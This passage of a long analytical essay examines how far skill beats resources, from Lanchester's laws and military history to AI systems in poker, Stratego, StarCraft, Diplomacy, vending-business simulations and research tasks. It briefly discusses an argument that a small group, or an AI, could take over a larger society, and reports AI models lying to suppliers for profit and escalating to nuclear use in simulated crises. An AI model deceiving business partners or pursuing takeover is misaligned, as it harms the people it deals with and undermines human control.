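Hindsight also makes such moves look more reliable than they are. One of Riker's main examples is Abraham Lincoln's debate with Stephen Douglas at Freeport, Illinois, in 1858. Lincoln asked Douglas whether settlers could keep slavery out of a territory. Saying yes would anger the South, and saying no would anger voters in Illinois. Douglas said yes and kept his Senate seat, but two years later his party split between North and South and Lincoln became president.

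But Douglas had already given the same answer in public and had angered the South by opposing a proslavery constitution for Kansas. Lincoln would also have won the electoral college in 1860 even if every vote against him had gone to a single opponent.

To judge the strategy fairly, we need to count the failed attempts. John Wilkerson did this for one version of it in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (1999). He collected amendments from the mid-1990s that opponents said were designed to wreck a bill by splitting its supporters. Members of Congress have plenty of practice at thinking one vote ahead, and he found that these amendments very rarely changed the outcome.

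## How much does skill decide wars?

An outnumbered army can still win if its soldiers are effective enough. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how effective they would have to be. His formulas allow skill and numbers to be compared directly, but real battles often don't follow them.

### Quality against numbers

Suppose B blue soldiers fight R red soldiers, and everyone can aim at any enemy. Each blue soldier puts b enemies out of action per hour, and each red soldier r. Red then loses bB soldiers an hour and blue loses rR. As both armies shrink, the quantity

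bB² − rR²

stays constant, and blue wins if it is positive. This is Lanchester's square law. If 100 blue soldiers face 300 red ones, each blue soldier must be more than nine times as effective as a red one. At exactly nine times, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out for the two-to-one case, the armies simply destroy each other. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

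In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, most of the larger army has to wait to fight. The quantity that stays constant is then bB − rR, and the 100 need to be only three times as effective to match the larger army. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that under this linear law, an army can no longer make up for poor fighting ability with a small increase in numbers.

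Good generalship can lower the requirement. If the 100 catch the 300 in three separate groups of 100 and fight them one after another, then under the square law they need to be only three times as effective instead of nine, so the maneuver helps as much as tripling every soldier's effectiveness.

Neither law fits recorded battles reliably. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the square law on daily records of two Second World War battles. The law did reasonably well for American forces on Iwo Jima, where the Japanese garrison was cut off from reinforcements. For German forces at Kursk, it did worse than guessing the average every day. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to chance.

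*Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* takes another formula from an analysis of historical land battles. In this formula, the attacker's casualties rise in proportion to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. A three-to-one advantage would double the attacker's losses, whereas Lanchester's model predicts that it would reduce them. This may be because commanders send their largest forces against the strongest defenses. The figure of nine is therefore only a rough guide to how much quality an outnumbered army needs.

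### How much do armies differ?

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure quality from battle records. In *A Genius for War* (1977), he estimated that German soldiers in the Second World War inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than their British and American opponents did, after allowing for circumstances such as who was defending. By the square law, that would let them match an army about 22% larger. Dupuy similarly estimated that 100 Germans were worth about 120 Allied soldiers.

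The historian John Sloan Brown objected in 1986 that Dupuy's sample contained too many of Germany's best divisions. But even if Dupuy was right, Germany's advantage was far too small to overcome odds of three to one, and Germany lost the war. The gap in skill can be much larger between armies with less similar training.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks the important difference is force employment, or how well an army uses its troops and weapons. His test case is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Biddle (1996) recounts in *Victory Misunderstood* that the coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the one-sided victory of 1967, and most published forecasts of its losses had been more than ten times too high.

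In a battle at a map line called 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops overran a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. They had made two basic mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions and gave no protection. Their outposts also sent no warning, so when the shooting began, many crews apparently thought it was an air raid and left their tanks to take cover.

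Biddle used a detailed computer simulation to fight the battle again with different mistakes and equipment.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Both, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
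| Control of the air only | Both | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Both | 40 |

American skill mattered too. When Biddle let the American formation become strung out and changed nothing else, its losses rose from 2 vehicles to more than 25.

The results are the reverse of the lamp shop, where becoming competent gained much more than perfecting the price. Correcting one mistake gained the Iraqis almost nothing, but when they corrected both, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles. Better weapons also made skill more valuable, because they let an army exploit mistakes that an army with older weapons could not have.

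However, the simulation can't measure how much an army would gain from being more skilled than the best armies. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the program gives both sides American-level performance unless the user adds mistakes. "Neither" therefore means troops as good as the Americans, with Iraqi equipment.

Exercises with real soldiers also suggest that skill can outweigh better equipment. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a resident force that simulates Iraqi-type tanks almost always beats visiting American units with better tanks. The resident force also knows the ground and practices there far more than any visitor, so its success reflects both skill and home advantage.

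Critics disputed Biddle's explanation of the war. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. He cited the battle at Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, whereas the coalition was mostly attacking. Press also cited Wadi al-Batin, where modern American tanks won at close range. Biddle answered that the Iraqis there showed little skill, since at least 76 of their tanks scored no more than about 11 hits. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected to drawing conclusions from one simulated battle, though Biddle had also used other evidence.

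Biddle and Press disagree partly because Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses in the Gulf War were so low, and Press mainly why the victory was so one-sided. In his later book *Military Power*, Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm better force employment. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), the book even says that the coalition would probably have won in 1991 anyway because of its technology. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that skill affects the winner's losses, but weak evidence that it decides who wins. The Dupuy Institute reports that Biddle has also called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor".

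### Ranking the generals

Ethan Arsht tried to measure the skill of individual commanders with a method from baseball. He collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia, according to We Are The Mighty, a military website. Generals gained points for victories, with more for beating a larger army, and lost points for defeats. The total estimates how many more battles a general won than an average general would have won with the same armies.

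Napoleon came first by a wide margin. Big Board Gaming's *Best General?* quotes a score of 16.7 for Napoleon and 7.4 for Julius Caesar, who came second. Napoleon won 38 of his 43 battles, so his score implies that an average general would have won about 21 of them. This difference puts him about two levels above his typical opponent. His score is also about five standard errors above average, so he is unlikely to be just the luckiest of 6,619 generals.

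But the score can't separate Napoleon's skill from the quality of his army. France had mass conscription, experienced troops and talented subordinate commanders, and a slightly above-average general might have won many battles with them. Adjusting for troop numbers can also penalize good generals. One reader objected that bringing more troops than the enemy to a battle is part of a general's job, and that a commander who keeps fighting at a disadvantage may be a poor one.

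There is too little data to judge most of the other generals. With two commanders per battle, the average general appears in about one battle. Generals who lose early may never get another army, and Wikipedia is more likely to cover the battles of famous commanders.

A commander can also win battles and still lose the war. In 1812 Napoleon won at Borodino and captured Moscow, but Russia refused to make peace, so he had to retreat and lost most of his army on the way home.

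### Resources and friction

If resources mostly decided wars, it should be easy to predict the results from national statistics. Political scientists often use the capability ratio, which compares countries' populations, industry and armed forces. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes, many of which end short of war. A machine-learning model they trained on the same data predicted them an order of magnitude better.

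So some of what had looked like luck was error caused by a crude formula. In the study of children's lives, by contrast, complex models hardly improved on a simple one.

Resources still matter. According to The Bulwark's review *Why War Still Surprises*, the historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *War and Power* (2025) that economic and technological strength makes a country more likely to win a war but can't guarantee victory. *Deficiency of Disparity* adds that broad measures of power leave out whether a country can get its forces to the battlefield, how ready they are and how they fight. Some of these factors depend on skill, but others on geography.

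The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small mishaps that make war harder in practice than on paper. Orders arrive late, wagons break down and units get lost in fog. He thought that in the Europe of his day, even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an army twice the size of his own.

Armies can prepare for friction, so it isn't pure luck. At 73 Easting, the American regiment crossed unfamiliar desert in a sandstorm without losing its formation, while the Iraqi outposts failed to send a one-word radio message. Mahnken and Watts suggested that differences in friction explained the Gulf War better than Biddle's theory did. If friction mostly hurts badly trained armies, it lengthens the skill chain instead of shortening it.

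### When the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a summary of his later book, gives the figures by half-century.

| Period | Wars | Share won by the weaker side |
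|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The odds were less extreme than "five times as powerful" suggests. Arreguín-Toft multiplied each country's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong countries have other commitments. So a country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent counts as more than five times as powerful.

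He thinks the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy attacks or resists the enemy's army, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or terrorizing civilians, tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used different ones. The difference in the weaker side's chances is about 1.7 levels, which would make choosing the right approach one of the most valuable strategic skills in this report.

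But countries don't choose strategies at random. Guerrillas need places to hide and a population that supports them, and both would help the weaker side whatever its strategy. The theory also explains little of the trend. Wars in which the two sides took different approaches rose from about 6% of the total in the first half-century to 22% in the last. At the rates above, that would raise the weaker side's share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but it actually rose by 39.

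Andrew Mack, whose earlier theory Arreguín-Toft disputes, emphasized motivation, because the weaker side is often fighting for survival while the stronger can withdraw. In Vietnam, the United States usually won pitched battles against North Vietnamese units, but the North learned to avoid them and kept fighting until the Americans left. Arreguín-Toft puts the ratio of power at about 53 to 1, but the United States never committed most of that power to the war, so the handicap North Vietnam overcame was much smaller than the ratio suggests.

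### Conquest by a few hundred men

Small forces won some of their most dramatic victories in the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and conquered the Aztec Empire within three years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a fleet and about a thousand soldiers.

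In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses these cases to argue that a small group with moderately better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer a much larger society. He was responding to a view he attributed to Grace and others, that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He writes about AI risk, and says that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

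The main reply was that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in June 1520. Smallpox then killed their new emperor and much of the army's leadership before Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and set off a civil war, which was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added that such conquests may require a period of chaos.

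Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, so Spaniards were only a small part of the army that took the city. Recruiting allies takes skill, but the Aztecs' neighbors already hated them and had their own reasons to fight. Even so, the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico, which matters more than who did most of the fighting to someone worried about a small, clever group gaining power.

Cortés's defeat of Pánfilo de Narváez in 1520 is better evidence of skill than the fall of the Aztec capital, because neither side had much advantage in weapons or immunity to disease. The governor of Cuba had sent Narváez to arrest Cortés with a Spanish force about three times the size of the one Cortés led against him. Cortés bribed some of Narváez's men, attacked at night, captured him and recruited most of his army.

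Pizarro's success depended less on originality. He seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, much as Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor 13 years earlier. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, but Atahualpa had presumably never heard of it. A trick that the opponent has never seen can give a large advantage even to a commander without unusual talent.

The Portuguese had no comparable help from disease, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses. Their ships carried heavy guns that most local fleets couldn't match, and they too found local allies. But they mostly took ports they could supply by sea, failed to capture Aden in 1513, and did not conquer the large empires inland. This suggests that epidemics and civil war account for much of the difference between capturing ports and conquering empires.

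Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same advantages as Cortés, and only four survived.

### How fast enemies adapt in Ukraine

The conquistadors won before their opponents had time to adapt. In Ukraine, where many analysts expected a quick Russian victory in 2022, both sides have had years to learn. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells at first hit their targets about 70% of the time. Six weeks later, he said, Russian jamming had cut the hit rate to 6%.

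Small attack drones went through a similar cycle. Each side learned to jam the other's radio links, so Russia began using drones controlled through a long optical fiber, which can't be jammed. Ukraine soon built its own, and both sides hung nets over roads to catch them.

The earlier formula for innovation and copying implies that an army needs about nine new weapons a year to stay one ahead on average if its enemy counters each one in six weeks. The Indian textile companies' rivals, by contrast, had failed to copy better management after eight years. An army can take apart a captured drone, and it has a stronger reason to hurry than a company does.

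Some innovations had lasting effects despite the countermeasures. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. This helped reopen a shipping route for grain. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched more than 100 drones from trucks inside Russia and destroyed bombers of types that Russia no longer makes. Russia can't recover those losses by inspecting trucks more carefully.

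This is good evidence that inventiveness helps a weaker country survive, but it is harder to say how much inventiveness helps such a country win. Drone crews get feedback every day, while a government may learn only once whether it was right to start an offensive. Ukraine also depended on foreign money and weapons, so its performance doesn't reflect skill alone.

### Few wars and no agreed end

A commander or strategy with a half-level advantage would win about 62% of wars. That advantage would reach two standard errors only after about 67 independent wars, by the formula used for a chief executive's decisions. The last half-century of Arreguín-Toft's data includes only 43 wars, fought by different countries with different weapons.

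The most lopsided wars also tend not to be fought, just as sports leagues tend to leave out the most lopsided matches. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that countries that knew how a fight would end could usually reach a settlement without it, so the outcomes of the wars that do occur will look more random than those of conflicts in general. A country so skilled that everyone expects it to win may achieve its greatest successes without going to war.

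Which side won a war can depend on when the outcome is judged. Napoleon's wars looked like a triumph in 1807, but by the end of 1815 he was in exile. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban returned to power 20 years later.

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. This is reasonable if the weaker side only needs to survive, but it raises the weaker side's share of wins. That share was 51.2% between 1950 and 1999, or 22 wars out of 43. If, say, ten of those 22 were stalemates or unfinished, the weaker side would have won only 12 of the 33 decided wars, or 36%.

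## How far have AI systems outplayed people at strategy and management?

Two players can repeat a game thousands of times and agree on who won each time, which countries at war can't do. Researchers have tested AI on games that increasingly resemble real contests, adding chance, hidden information, time pressure and negotiation. AI has beaten the best people at games with each of the first three, but apparently not yet at one that depends on negotiation.

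### Hidden cards

Poker adds chance and hidden cards. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em that learned by playing against copies of itself. After a practice hand, it calculated how much better each alternative would have done and made the better choices more likely next time. In real games it also searched ahead, and it chose an action for every hand it could be holding so that its bets wouldn't give its cards away. Computing the basic strategy would have cost about $144.

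A program that plays a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed not to lose on average to a single opponent, but it could lose on average to five, so nobody could be sure in advance that this kind of training would work.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The researchers had estimated and subtracted much of the luck in each hand. Without that correction, the standard error would have been about 10, too large to show that Pluribus was better than the professionals.

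An edge of 4.8 is about what a strong professional earns against ordinary opponents, so the best professionals were well short of the skill ceiling, even in a game with so much luck. Some of their beliefs about good play were also wrong. Pluribus often made a kind of bet that poker players traditionally consider a mistake. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus, an earlier two-player program, beat champions with unusually large bets that top players didn't use at the time.

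General-purpose language models are much weaker at poker than specialized programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them over 5,000 hands each against a leading poker program. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3 also misread about 2% of its own hands, so some of its losses came from those errors rather than poor strategy. No person played the same match, so we can't tell how GPT-5.3 compares with a professional.

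### Hidden pieces

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges an army of 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A poker player has to consider 1,326 possible hands for an opponent, while a Stratego player faces more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.

DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games of Stratego on a popular website in April 2022, ranking third among the site's players (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars (2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. Before each move, it generates many guesses at how the opponent's pieces are arranged, simulates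 its candidate moves against each one, and shifts toward the moves that turn out best.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and Ataraxos did not adapt to him.

The match is stronger evidence that top players had room to improve than the score alone suggests. Ataraxos scored 85%, counting draws as half, in a game where a former championship finalist had said that margins between top players are razor thin because everyone has to take risks. Those risks didn't keep a better player from winning by a wide margin. The best people had similar results because they were all well short of the best possible play by a similar amount, as in Guess the Digit of Pi.

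Fog of War chess, where players can't see most of the enemy's pieces, produced a similar result. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4.

However, Stratego has fixed rules and equal armies, and a computer can simulate it perfectly. A person playing nonstop, at half an hour a game, would need about 9,300 years to play 163 million games. Ataraxos shows that AI can reach superhuman play despite hidden information, but it doesn't show that AI could learn to fight wars from the few that have happened.

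### Time pressure

In the computer game StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and commands hundreds of units at once, but sees only what is near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then trained for 44 days in a league of AI players, some of which specialized in finding the others' weaknesses. In 2019 it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

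AlphaStar's play was not superhuman. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, so more than 100 people could have ranked above it. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing it, so they had little chance to study it. Brown and Sandholm note that people had learned to beat earlier programs for StarCraft II and the team game Dota 2 after gaining more experience against them.

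Speed makes these results hard to interpret, because a program that clicks ten times as fast as a person can win with a poor plan. DeepMind therefore limited how fast AlphaStar could act. In a simplified version of the training, a much tighter limit weakened the program. A looser limit also weakened it slightly, perhaps because its training went more toward controlling individual units and less toward learning different strategies.

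No later program appears to have beaten the best StarCraft II players under such limits, but one has beaten top players of a simpler game, Generals.io. Players expand across a grid to find and capture an enemy base hidden by fog. Everyone can make one move every half second, so faster clicking doesn't help. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for a week on four graphics chips. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player.

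Faster thinking may still explain much of this lead. A program can take in the whole board every half second for hours without getting tired, while a person given ten seconds a move might play far better. Fast thinking would help in a battle, but a government usually has weeks to decide whether to start a war. The result is therefore better evidence of room to improve on human play in tactics than in grand strategy.

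### Negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a planning program with a language model that wrote its messages. In 40 anonymous online games, it averaged 25.8% of the points, about twice its opponents' average, and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. But its opponents were members of an online league rather than the world's best players, and five-minute turns left little time to negotiate.

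Cicero's success also seems to come mainly from its choice of moves and to owe little to its diplomacy, according to an analysis cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). More recent work has not settled how good AI could get at this game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that lets any language model play the full game, which helps in comparing models with each other. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a program against other programs in a version without negotiation.

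AI can out-argue champion debaters in short text chats, but keeping an alliance together is a different task. The game Diplomacy tests only part of that task, because its players need not deal with each other again after the game, while a country that betrays an ally may need that ally ten years later.

### Smaller margins than in chess

The table converts the results against top human players into levels. The poker row is based on an assumed standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, the usual figure.

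| Contest | AI's score | Levels ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hands of six-player poker | 52% | 0.1 |
| Generals.io, two top players | 74% and 64% | 1.0 and 0.6 |
| Fog of War chess | 80% | 1.4 |
| Stratego | 85% | 1.7 |

In ordinary chess, Stockfish is an estimated four levels above Carlsen. The margins here are smaller partly because of chance and the need to play unpredictably, which sometimes lets the weaker player guess right by luck. The programs may also be far from perfect, since some cost very little to train, so these figures are lower bounds on how much better than people it is possible to play.

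Even so, they lower my estimate of how reliably a better strategist could win a single contest from a bad position. If doubling an army were worth one level, a lead of 1.7 levels would make up for being outnumbered by only about three to one.

### Shops run by AI

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models had to run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the human baseline, but that baseline was one person playing once. Even Claude sometimes broke down. In one run it failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and then sent emails complaining that the fee was still due.

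A successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs, which made both tests, estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Skill can therefore make a large difference in the simulation, but its designers decided how customers and suppliers would react. A real vending machine might have too few customers for even a perfect manager to make that much.

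Scores can also change for reasons other than skill. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored much lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but was better aligned than other recent Claude models. Some earlier models had made money by lying to suppliers. If Opus 4.8 earned less because it was more honest, its lower score doesn't mean it was a worse strategist.

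Simple rules still beat many language models at managing stock. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit cost money, and four out of five did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules. Most models also did worse than a fixed rule in Bansal and colleagues' produce-wholesaler test. Both studies compared models with rules, not people, so they show that the models had room to improve but not whether human managers do too.

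Real customers talked AI shopkeepers into bad deals, a weakness that had mostly not shown up with simulated customers. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, passed up an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15, and let employees persuade it to give discounts. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly avoided weekly losses, but people could still talk them into bad deals. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar AI-run shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give its stock away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

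Neither trial compared the AI with a person running a similar shop. Most shopkeepers would presumably have refused to give everything away, so the trials are evidence against the claim that AI could already manage a business better than people. They don't change the estimate of how much better than people a player could be, because a player who makes beginner's mistakes can't show how good the best play would be.

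### Language models in war games

Studies of language models in war games have mostly examined how the models behave rather than how well they play. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but could be more aggressive. This comparison measures how closely the models resemble experts, and a model that played far better than the experts would also differ from them.

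In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. That is a good reason not to put these models in charge of a crisis, but the study had no human players, so it can't show whether the models would outplay a government. Winning a simulated crisis would also depend on the designer's assumptions about when a threatened country backs down. So far, these war games provide almost no evidence about how much room there is to outplay people in war.

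### Choosing experiments

The best comparison of AI systems with human experts outside games comes from research management. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether humans or AI systems are better at choosing experiments to improve AI systems. There were eight problems, such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The human or AI researcher decided what to try and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer wrote the code for everyone, which separates judgment from coding speed.

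The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a given score, a model with that efficiency would need about 17. An average AI run cost $282. An expert cost $9,123, which would pay for roughly 75 hours of work at the assumed salary, so the experts were not short of time to think.

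This raises the estimate of how much room there is for improvement in managing research, though the best of about three experts may be well below the best in the world. It doesn't mean the results were 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

The models won without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component missing from the published literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either. Most of the better entries combined known methods, so the advantage came from choosing and combining them well. That skill could be valuable in business too, since many factories still don't use methods that others have used for decades.

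Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. This would be a serious weakness in business or war, where luck has a larger effect and repeating an experiment is often impossible.

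Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated how close models come to the best possible predictions. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much the scores varied by chance. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the estimated irreducible error. Models could therefore still predict experiments better, but by less than their raw errors suggest.

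TasteVal gives everyone a problem to solve, while a chief executive also has to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. A LessWrong commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, while the models had no such chance. A test that scores agreement with experts also can't identify a model whose judgment is better than theirs.

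### When nobody can check the answer

AI has made its most impressive advances in mathematics, where it solved a Millennium Problem in 2026. Mathematicians can check proofs, so even a weak problem-solver can succeed by making many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 500 attempts and a reliable checker give a 99% chance of finding a correct proof. Without the checker, the solver has to pick an attempt blindly and is right 1% of the time.

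A general choosing among 500 invasion plans is in much the same position as the solver without a checker. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how far AI could outplay people in war, though the ability to reason through many steps may help in both.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of this problem. For four of their tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and took away the practice scores. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, relative to experts who had worked with the scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. One way the models worked around the missing scores was to build their own tests, often from public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. A company can similarly test a product in one city before a wider launch, but a government can't run a small trial of an invasion.
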